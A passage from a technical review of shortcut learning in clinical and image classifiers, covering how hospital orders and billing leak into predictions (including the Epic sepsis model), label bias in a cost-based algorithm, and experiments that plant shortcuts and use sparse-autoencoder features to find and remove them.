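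*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that reviewing performance by subgroup also cannot reveal differences in the image signal that nobody recorded, because it divides patients by recorded categories. The known cases include only the shortcuts that researchers found, so they cannot show how many these methods missed.

| Method | Shortcuts it exposed | Did someone have to suspect the shortcut first? |
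|---|---|---|
| External validation | Hospital in pneumonia X-rays (Zech and colleagues); data source in COVID-19 X-rays (DeGrave and colleagues) | No, but it does not identify the cue and can miss cues that both sites share |
| Keeping hospitals apart when splitting the data | Hospital signature in tissue slides (Howard and colleagues) | The hospital, yes; the specific trace, no |
| Predicting the confounder from the image | Hospital and department (Zech and colleagues); scanner (Badgeley and colleagues); medical centre (de Jong and colleagues); camera (Stojnić and colleagues) | Yes, and success shows only that the information is present |
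| Changing how strongly the cue and the label go together in training | Hospital (Zech and colleagues); medical centre (Carretero and colleagues); magnetic strength (Won and colleagues) | Yes |
| Matching | Patient and hospital variables in hip X-rays (Badgeley and colleagues) | Yes, and every variable must be on record |
| Review of errors, then of subgroups | Chest drain (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | Not for the review of errors; yes for the subgroup scores |
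| Automatic grouping of errors | Chest drain (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues; *Slicing Through Bias*) | No, but a person must work out what a group has in common |
| Saliency maps | Markers, image edges and shoulders (DeGrave and colleagues) | No, but a person must interpret the highlighted area |
| Generated images | Markers and image borders (DeGrave and colleagues) | No, but a further test must show that the model uses the difference |
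| Adding, removing or swapping the cue | Markers (DeGrave and colleagues); ink (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*); rulers (Winkler and colleagues) | Yes |
| Networks trained to detect one cue | Contrast and sharpness (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes |

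## Billing codes, test orders and other traces of hospital practice

A chest drain is a trace of treatment in an X-ray that otherwise shows the patient. Such traces make up much of the data in an electronic health record. Along with measurements such as blood pressure, the record contains the staff's orders, prescriptions and charges, and notes that are often written with a template.

A single entry in a medical record can reflect both the patient's condition and the staff's behaviour. Troponin, for example, is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Its level in the blood reflects the state of the patient's heart, but the fact that someone ordered the test usually means a doctor suspected a heart attack. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call entries that result from a clinician's decision "clinician-initiated". They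 exclude routine orders, because a test that every patient gets isn't evidence that a clinician suspected anything.

Even the amount of data in a patient's record can indicate how ill they are. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in the fourth class of the anaesthetists' scale of ill health had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in the first, healthiest class. A model could therefore estimate the severity of illness from the number of entries alone.

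Researchers have made similar mistakes. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed the rhythm to the body clock, but later work showed that it arose at least partly because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

### What the timing of a blood test predicts

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well test results and the decision to test predict survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in one year, and predicted which patients would be alive three years later. For each of 272 types of laboratory test, they started with the patient's age, sex and race, then added either the test's result or its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since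 the previous test of the same type.

For 233 of the 272 types of test, merely having had the test was associated with whether a patient survived. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. The other 22, which were associated with a lower risk of death, included cholesterol tests and others typical of routine check-ups.

The timing of a white blood cell count can be strongly associated with survival. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4 per cent were alive three years later, compared with 93.0 per cent of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4 per cent of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who are well. Survival also varied with the time between tests, from 78.9 per cent after a normal count taken less than a day after the previous one to above 95 per cent after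 an abnormal count taken at least a year after it.

Timing or results improved the prediction for 174 types of test, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them. Timing and results often each added information that the other lacked.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately used crude models that each considered one type of test and ignored the patient's diagnoses and drugs. A richer model might therefore get the same information from other entries. Some blood values also vary with the time of day for biological reasons. The study shows that staff behaviour is highly predictive, but not how much a model with the full record would rely on it.

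### Predicting outcomes from charges

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model can perform using such behaviour without any test results. They used billing data from 42.9 million admissions of more than one day to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The data listed what each hospital charged for but contained no laboratory values, vital signs or notes.

One patient's hospital bill for the first day included a heart tracing, two troponin tests, aspirin, heparin and a room with heart monitoring. Anyone with medical training would guess from these charges that the doctors suspected a heart attack.

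The researchers built three sets of models. The first used only demographic data, such as age, sex and type of insurance. The second added information available on admission, such as whether the patient came through the emergency department and the specialty of the admitting doctor. The third also used the charges from the first calendar day. The researchers compared this third set with published models that used full records from two hospitals, including notes and test results.

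| Outcome | Share of patients | AUROC with first-day charges | AUROC with full records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.7% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of at least seven days | 20.7% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The charges models came close to the full-record models despite several disadvantages. For a patient who arrived at 11.30 pm, they had only half an hour of charges, whereas the full-record models had 24 hours of data. The researchers also used far less computing time to tune them. *Application of machine learning approaches to administrative claims data* (MacKay, Stubna and colleagues, 2021) reported similar figures using insurance claims from 770,777 Medicare patients: 0.88 for death within 30 days and 0.73 for rehospitalisation. However, the inputs included the billing category for the stay itself, which a hospital normally finalises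 after it knows what it has treated.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders". Their experiment shows that charges, together with basic facts about the patient, are enough for a good score, but not that models with full records rely on charges. Those models could reach the same score through blood pressure and laboratory values. To test for reliance, researchers would need to change the orders in a record while keeping the measurements fixed, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays.

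An AUROC of 0.89 for death means that the model wrongly ranks about 11 per cent of pairs of patients in which one died and one survived, compared with 5 per cent at 0.95. The models that used the full record therefore made about half as many ranking errors, but this is only a rough comparison because the two sets of models used different patients and hospitals.

The researchers also trained a model only on heart-attack patients, and it predicted the outcomes of later heart-attack patients better than the general model did. They suggest that the same billing charge means different things in different settings, so a model that infers doctors' thinking does better within one diagnosis. This is plausible, but they didn't test a model based on physiology, which might have improved just as much with specialised training.

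### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early antibiotics save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It applied a form of logistic regression to data in the patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

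The label and inputs of Epic's sepsis model both depended on what staff did. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the same order could both mark the onset of sepsis and raise the model's score.

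Billing codes are a poor record of who has sepsis. In *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis*, a study from late 2025, only 30.7 per cent of severe cases had the correct code, and the figure fell to 5.5 per cent when the chart did not name sepsis. A language model trained to predict the code from the chart could therefore do well by finding the word "sepsis", which a doctor normally writes after suspecting the disease.

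In 2021, Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies use. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 reported by Epic. It raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay.

This didn't show whether the model relied on the staff's suspicions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined that question in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They dated the staff's suspicion of sepsis from the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. In 85 per cent of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then calculated the AUROC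 with different cut-offs, and compared Epic's model with a simple one that received vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders.

| Predictions included | Epic model | Model without orders |
|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | not reported |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before the first order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 0.51 |

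Before staff showed any suspicion, Epic's model did no better than guessing. But its reliance on orders cannot explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because the model without orders also fell, by 0.09 compared with Epic's 0.15. Sepsis is harder to detect early, when there is less data. The scoring may also have contributed, because the researchers gave each stay the highest score the model had produced before the cut-off, and an earlier cut-off leaves fewer scores to choose from. The extra 0.06 that Epic's model lost is a better, though still rough, indication of how much it depended on orders.

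A lower score at a new hospital does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut, because the patients may also be harder to assess. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an evaluation of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients.

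Epic released a second version in 2022, an ensemble of decision trees that each health system trains on its own patients. Its label follows Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when they excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For the cases it caught, the model typically warned 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the health system.

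These results are much better, but the new version still produces many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

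Both the inputs and the label also still depend on what staff do. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the inputs still include procedures and the drugs that staff give. In Wong and colleagues' study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If the model correctly flagged a patient whom nobody treated, the study would have counted the alert as false. A false alarm could also prompt staff to order a culture and antibiotics, and the patient could then be recorded as having sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals adopted the new version, which suggests that this effect was small.

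### When the label is the problem

A shortcut is a feature of the input, but the label can also measure the wrong thing. A model can then predict the label accurately from sensible evidence and still produce harmful advice.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care, such as more appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more.

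Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. At the score that led to automatic enrolment for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same illnesses because Black patients had less access to care. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

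The checks that exposed shortcuts in imaging might have missed this problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that such models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. Testing at another hospital wouldn't help if access to care were just as unequal there. An auditor who inspected a model's features might find only earlier illnesses, drugs and visits, all of which look relevant to a patient's needs.

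The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to change the label, so that a new version predicted a combination of cost and chronic illness. This reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the decisive fault was treating cost as a measure of need, rather than model bias in the usual sense. Changing the model's internal features could not have fixed that choice of label.

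*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) separates four problems that researchers often confuse when predicting outcomes from clinical records. The table gives an example of each problem and a way to deal with it.

| Problem | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Later information enters an earlier prediction | A model uses discharge codes to predict risk on admission | Give the model only what staff could see at the time |
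| The inputs reveal staff suspicion | A sepsis model raises its score after a blood culture order | Compare the time of the alert with the time of the first order |
| The label reflects hospital practice | Sepsis counts only if the hospital bills for it | Check how and when staff produce the label |
| Treatment changes the outcome | Patients who get early antibiotics die less often, so they look low-risk | State that the prediction assumes usual care, and use a causal study to judge treatments |

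### Whether a doctor's order is legitimate evidence

Agniel and colleagues object to treating the effects of hospital practice as noise. A doctor who orders a blood test at 4 am has seen the patient, heard the complaint and drawn on years of experience. Often nothing else in the record reflects that judgement, so a model that ignores the test order loses information about the patient.

This argument is convincing for some uses. A hospital predicting how many beds and nurses it will need tomorrow has no reason to ignore what its doctors already suspect. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend models based on charges for this kind of planning. They also suggest comparing such a model with one that reads scans directly, because a disagreement could mean that the doctor or the scan model has missed something.

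The same information is harmful in two situations, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order a lactate test for 100 patients whom they suspect of having it, and 40 of these patients develop it, as do 10 of the other 900. A model that uses only whether the test was ordered gives the tested patients a risk of 40 per cent and the others a risk of 1.1 per cent, and has an AUROC of 0.87.

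Suppose the hospital then adds lactate to the standard tests on admission. Every patient now has an order, so the model gives all 1,000 a risk of 40 per cent. It predicts 400 cases instead of 50, and its AUROC falls to 0.5. This happens even though the patients are the same, because an order no longer reflects a doctor's suspicion.

Real hospitals do change their practice in this way. Kamran and colleagues note that US quality measures encourage hospitals to treat sepsis early, and Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new diagnoses. The model's advice can also change practice. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test, gets a normal result and rules out the disease, while the model's risk estimate stays high because the test was ordered. If the doctor then orders more tests to explain the high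 estimate, the new records will no longer resemble the training data.

The other harmful case is a model meant to warn doctors before they act. In the example, the model flags the 40 patients whose sepsis doctors already suspected and gives its lowest score to the 10 they missed, who most need a warning. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes how an algorithm may report a low risk simply because nobody ordered a test, depending on how it handles missing data.

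The same cue can be good evidence in a model for planning beds and a shortcut in a model for early warning. An auditor who found a dictionary feature for lactate orders couldn't tell which it was from the feature's description alone. They would also need to know when staff will see the prediction and what they will do with it.

Developers can design a model to make predictions before a clinician orders a test. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* tested a model that used only data available for nearly every patient on arrival in the emergency department, such as age, vital signs and medical history, and it had an AUROC of about 0.77. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* excluded patients who had received antibiotics or had cultures taken in the 48 hours before the prediction. These restrictions don't remove every trace of suspicion. As *When Clinical Judgment Becomes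 a Predictive Shortcut* notes, a clinician may be worried before recording anything that shows it, and that worry could already affect the inputs, for example if nurses check the patient more often.

Filling in missing test results doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, published in November 2026, describes a model that uses 39 blood measurements and receives estimates for any that staff didn't take. The researchers acknowledge that the model can still partly recover which tests staff ordered, and they ran control analyses to measure how much this contributed to its predictions.

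A warning that follows a doctor's suspicion can still be useful if it speeds up treatment. A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, compared emergency care with and without staff access to Epic's sepsis warnings. Patients whose staff had access received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial appeared before Epic released the second version of its model, so it supports the earlier version, which did no better than guessing before the first order in Michigan. The trial measured the effect of showing staff the warnings, and warnings can affect care even if someone on the ward already suspects sepsis.

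## Experiments in which the shortcut was planted

An auditor inspecting a real hospital model doesn't know in advance which shortcuts it uses, if any. If the inspection finds none, the model may have none, or the auditor may have missed one. Researchers avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. They choose a cue, arrange the training data so that the cue accompanies the label, and train a model on that data. Because they know what an inspection should find, they can score it.

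Most of these experiments score an inspection indirectly. The researchers remove the suspect features and test the model on balanced data, in which every combination of label and cue is equally common. If worst-group accuracy rises, the removed features probably carried at least part of the cue. But this is evidence that the inspection detected the cue only if whoever chose the features didn't already know which cue was planted. A more direct score would count how often inspectors name the planted cue and how often they wrongly flag a harmless feature.

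### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, the four-step inspection procedure, in an experiment with a planted shortcut. They used Bias in Bios, a public collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

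The classifier was linear and used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for several places in each layer. They then used attribution to find the features with the largest effect on the classifier's accuracy. This gave a set of 67 features, which they call a circuit.

The researchers inspected all 67 features by hand, looking at the passages of general text that activated each one most and the words whose predicted probability changed most when they ablated it. They therefore considered what a feature does in the language model as well as when it is active, which partly addresses Liu and Deng's objection to labels based only on activating text. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as those that promote female-associated words in biographies of women, and ablated them.

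| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on male professors and female nurses | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Same, after ablating the 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, after ablation and further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Same, after ablating 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Same, after ablating 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
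| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy here is the share of biographies where the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender scores about 50 per cent.

The first two columns also show where the errors were. Let a be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, for whom gender and profession point the same way, and c the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. Each pair makes up half of the test set, and for the second pair a correct answer on profession is a wrong answer on gender. So

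profession accuracy = (a + c) ÷ 2

gender accuracy = (a + 1 − c) ÷ 2

Solving these for the untreated classifier gives 99.3 per cent for a and 24.5 per cent for c. After ablation, a is 92.5 per cent and c is 84.5 per cent. For the classifier trained on balanced data, a is 92.4 per cent and c is 93.6 per cent. Ablation therefore lowered a only by removing the shortcut's unfair advantage. But ablation alone left c, the accuracy on female professors and male nurses, about nine points below that of the balanced classifier.

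Choosing features by reading them worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels. The label-based choice gave the same profession accuracy but a lower worst-group accuracy. Marks and colleagues also tried to inspect individual neurons, but gave up because almost none made sense to them.

The experiment has a serious weakness as a test of detection, because the researchers who judged the features had planted the shortcut and knew it was gender. SHIFT doesn't require that knowledge, but nobody in this experiment used SHIFT without it. Marks and colleagues also didn't inspect a classifier without the shortcut, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate. Most of the 67 features were irrelevant, so an inspector who rejected features freely would have done well.

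### Whether single words were enough

English biographies reveal gender mostly through a few words, such as "she", "his" and "Mr", which makes the test easier than it looks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the experiment with dictionaries at different points in the model, including the embedding, the first step, where the model looks up a fixed vector for each token. The model has not yet combined a word with its neighbours at that stage, so a feature can respond only to the token itself.

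| Where the researchers ablated gender features | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding and all layers | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| All layers, without the embedding | 84% |
| One newer (TopK) dictionary in a late layer | 90% |

Features that amount to a list of gendered words thus produced nearly all of the improvement. Anyone could write such a list after reading a few biographies and delete those words before training the classifier.

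SHIFT may well work on harder cues that depend on how words combine, such as a doctor's growing concern over the course of a note, but success with pronouns is poor evidence that it does. The result is more encouraging for the crudest documentation artifacts, such as a hospital's section headers and separators, because they are fixed strings, as pronouns are. However, a simple text search could also expose those artifacts.

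### Turning the experiment into a benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues developed SHIFT into an automatic test for comparing dictionaries, called spurious correlation removal. It scores a dictionary by how much of the possible improvement its features deliver:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) ÷ (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

A score of 0 means that ablation brought no improvement, and a score of 1 means it worked as well as training on balanced data. Marks and colleagues' ablation of 55 features would score (88.5 − 61.9) ÷ (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

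The researchers replaced the human inspector with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, Claude received the passages that activated the feature most and the words that the feature promotes. It then rated from 0 to 4 how closely the feature was related to each concept on a list. After the researchers adjusted the instructions using 60 examples they had labelled themselves, Claude's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude often gave a rating of 0 to features that were related to a concept. In an audit, that error could leave a shortcut unnamed or lead the auditor to reject evidence that the audited model ought to use.

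The list of concepts already included gender, the planted cue, so the language model did not have to generate it. A faster version of the benchmark leaves out the language model and selects the features that most affect a second classifier, which is trained to predict the planted cue. This version works for comparing dictionaries, the benchmark's purpose, but it requires labels for the cue.

The most useful lesson for auditing came from preparing the experiments, which showed that a classifier does not always learn a shortcut planted in its training data. Classifiers trained on male professors and female nurses relied mainly on gender with Pythia-70M, but mainly on profession with the larger Gemma-2-2B, where one training setting reduced gender accuracy to below 55 per cent. Karvonen and colleagues changed the settings until the classifier used both signals. With Gemma, they then reversed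 the original task by removing the profession features to improve the prediction of gender. They also selected pairs of categories for which the classifier reached at least 60 per cent accuracy on both signals. Some of these pairs came from Amazon reviews, with product type and the reviewer's opinion in place of profession and gender.

An inspection that finds no trace of a planted cue may therefore be correct. Researchers have to check that the model relies on the cue before counting the inspection as a failure. The selection also limits the benchmark to cases in which both signals were strong.

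Newer dictionary types such as TopK clearly outperformed the older type with a sparsity penalty, and they did best with roughly 20 to 100 features active at a time. The researchers found no principled way to decide how many features to remove, and larger models needed more removed.

### Missing features and larger models

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) argue that dictionaries trained on general text miss concepts that are rare there but common in a particular field. They propose training a general dictionary further on text from that field. For the biographies, they used five examples to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar text and continued training Pythia's dictionaries on it. The specialised dictionaries had 908 features active above a low threshold, compared with 602 for the general ones.

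Worst-group accuracy after ablation was 88.5 per cent with the specialised dictionaries and 76.0 per cent with the general ones. Further training of the classifier raised these figures to 89.5 and 89.0 per cent. Muhamed and colleagues chose the features to ablate using gender labels from balanced data, but their figures for the general dictionaries are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained by reading the features. The gap before further training may therefore reflect different ways of choosing features as well as different dictionaries.

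In a test more relevant to an audit, they cut the general dictionaries to an eighth of their size, to imitate a dictionary that lacks many of the features it needs. Ablation then left gender accuracy at 68.2 per cent and raised worst-group accuracy only to 48.6 per cent. Further training brought it to 57.1 per cent. With the same small dictionaries after specialised training, the figures were 78.8 and 88.5 per cent. An auditor with a poor dictionary could remove every suspicious feature in it and still leave the model relying heavily on the shortcut.

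Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, ran the biography test on larger models and looked for a faster way to choose features. Their method, CircuitLasso, fits a linear regression that predicts the label from the features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest weights. On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908, not counting the time spent on inspection. However, a large weight shows only that a feature predicts the label, not that the classifier's output depends on it.

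| Worst-group accuracy | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8% | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, then further training | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.4% | 91.7% | 90.5% |

Ablation alone was much less effective on the Gemma models. On the 2B model, SHIFT reduced gender accuracy from 79.5 to 51.6 per cent, which is almost ideal, but profession accuracy rose only from 69.6 to 72.8 per cent. Retraining the classifier on the same confounded biographies then raised profession accuracy to 94.2 per cent, so the activations must still have contained evidence of profession. The original classifier had probably given that evidence little weight because gender was enough to fit the training data.

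This affects how an auditor should interpret step four of the procedure. If accuracy stays poor after ablation, the auditor may conclude that the suspect features were not part of the shortcut, or that the model could not do the task without them. On Gemma-2-2B, both conclusions would have been wrong. Two simpler methods reached about 87 per cent accuracy in the worst group on this model without the retraining that SHIFT needed, so the dictionary's advantage here is far from obvious.

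### Backgrounds behind birds

With images, Fel and colleagues tried a different kind of repair. Instead of ablating features after training, they discourage reliance during training by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × average of (attribution of the cue)²

The attribution is for the cue's direction in activation space, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model may still encode the cue, but using it raises the loss.

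They first tested this on their perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds. To find the background direction, they pasted each of 64 birds onto both a land and a water scene and averaged the differences between the activations. They then trained DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, together with a classifier. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6 per cent without the penalty and between 93 and 97.7 per cent with it, depending on how they calculated the attribution. Because training the encoder may shift a penalised cue to a new direction, they recalculated the direction at regular intervals.

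The experiment shows that a model can learn the right rule from data in which the shortcut always gives the right answer, provided that someone points out the shortcut. The researchers supplied the pairs of pictures that define the background, so the experiment doesn't test whether a method can find the shortcut.

### Finding a chest drain without drain labels

Fel and colleagues then tested whether a language model could point out the shortcut. The shortcut was the chest drain, which a radiologist had earlier noticed when reviewing a pneumothorax model's errors. From CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, they built a training set of 1,152 images, one per patient. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder that they left unchanged.

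The search for the shortcut began with a dictionary of 12,288 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated the training images with a collapsed lung from those without. For each one, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received the five training X-rays that activated the feature most, with the active regions highlighted. Claude wrote a short description of the feature and scored it from 0 to 10, without drain labels or information about how the feature related to the diagnosis.

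Fel and colleagues ran this with two sets of instructions. In the first, they explained that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data had a drain, and asked how specifically each feature marked a tube or similar line. This gave 24 features with a score of at least 8. In the second, they didn't mention drains and asked only whether a feature marked something other than evidence of a collapsed lung. This gave 38 features, including 18 of the first 24.

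The result with the general instructions comes closer to detecting an unnamed shortcut than anything in the biography experiments. One of the 38 descriptions in the list is "oblique chest drain / thoracostomy tube coursing across the hemithorax", which an auditor would hardly overlook. The general instructions did help the language model by including medical devices among their examples of suspicious cues, but an auditor of a medical model would reasonably include the same examples.

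The other 20 features included electrodes, printed text and the borders of the image. Some may be real shortcuts, since very ill patients are more likely to wear electrodes, and others may be false alarms. The researchers couldn't tell which were which, because they had planted only the drain and had labels for nothing else.

The 120 features were also chosen because they separated the two diagnoses, not because they affected the classifier, so the list would have been the same for a classifier that ignored drains completely. In this experiment, the planted link and the poor worst-group accuracy suggested that the classifier relied on drains. In an ordinary audit, such a list would show only that the encoder represents drains, and the auditor would still have to ablate the features or edit the images to test whether the classifier relies on them.

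### How far the chest-drain repair can be trusted

Without treatment, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent for the same kind of classifier trained on balanced data. When Fel and colleagues applied their penalty to directions derived from the features the language model chose, several versions matched or exceeded 56.0 per cent. They describe this as exceeding balanced training.

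The test set is too small to support that claim. It had 25 patients for each combination of diagnosis and drain, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and the rise from 33.3 to 56.0 per cent amounts to about six patients. An accuracy of 56 per cent is 14 of 25 patients, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 37 to 73 per cent. The researchers averaged three training runs, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few patients. Worst-group accuracy is also especially noisy because it is the lowest of the four groups' accuracies.

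The target was also low. With two possible answers, 56 per cent is only slightly better than chance, so even the balanced classifier was of little use for the patients it classified least accurately.

Another problem is how the researchers turned the features into directions. They used 600 more X-rays, 150 for each combination of diagnosis and drain, and scored each image by how strongly it activated the chosen features. Among patients with the same diagnosis, they then compared the 40 per cent with the highest scores and the 40 per cent with the lowest. The average difference gave one direction, and further analysis of the differences gave up to seven more. Together, the eight directions captured nearly all of the drain direction that the researchers had calculated from drain labels.

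This calculation used no drain labels, but the researchers needed them to assemble the 600 images. In the confounded training set, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, so patients with the same diagnosis could not be compared with and without a drain. Fel and colleagues also used a validation set with known drain status to choose the strength of the penalty and the number of directions. Repeating the procedure as described therefore requires images with known drain status, which a hospital could use to train a balanced classifier or measure worst-group accuracy directly.

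The descriptions show that a language model can recognise a drain among a dictionary's features without drain labels. The evidence that those features are enough to repair the classifier is much weaker, because the repair depended on labelled data and was tested on only a handful of patients.

### Muting features with a few labels

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a conference paper from April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues accept that somebody must know the shortcut and ask how few labels are enough. They train a dictionary on the activations just before a model's final classifier. They then correlate each feature's activity with the presence of the cue and set the most correlated 1 per cent of features to zero.

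One of their tests used skin images from the ISIC collection. Coloured bandages appeared in half of the images of harmless lesions but in only 0.5 per cent of those of malignant ones. A model that relies on the bandages will tend to call a cancer harmless if there is a bandage beside it. With 25 labelled images for each combination of diagnosis and bandage, muting raised the worst-group accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image network, from 33.5 to 74.9 per cent. Using labelled images of only the harmless lesions gave nearly the same result. On Waterbirds, the same network's worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9 to 83.3 per cent.

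Success depended on the network as well as the cue. AlexNet, an older network, benefited less. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy rose from 20.2 to 41.2 per cent, while two established methods that use the same labels reached 53.1 and 58.4 per cent.

Ahsan and colleagues also report that accuracy stays about the same as they mute more features, until they have muted over 70 per cent of them. They present this as an advantage, because users don't have to choose the number carefully. But if muting a small share of the dictionary has a similar effect to muting a very large share, an auditor can learn little from the improvement about which features carried the shortcut.

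### Detection without labels or names

In *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026) try to work without any labels. They use models that classify an image by comparing its activation with the activations of captions, such as "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair". Their method, DIAL, requires a user to name the suspected cue, while a second version, DIAL+, searches for the cue automatically.

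DIAL+ ablates each feature in each image and records the features whose removal changes the predicted class. It then looks for unusual images, whose activations lie far from the centre of their predicted class or disagree with their nearest neighbours. It treats the features whose removal most often changes the prediction in these images as suspects, and removes their directions from the activations. Unlike the search for chest drains, this procedure tests from the start whether a feature affects the output.

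| Worst-group accuracy | Untreated | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour of celebrities, larger model | 73.35% | 85.24% | 85.15% |
| Waterbirds, larger model | 31.93% | 68.69% | 69.18% |
| Waterbirds, smaller model | 41.37% | 52.82% | 42.26% |
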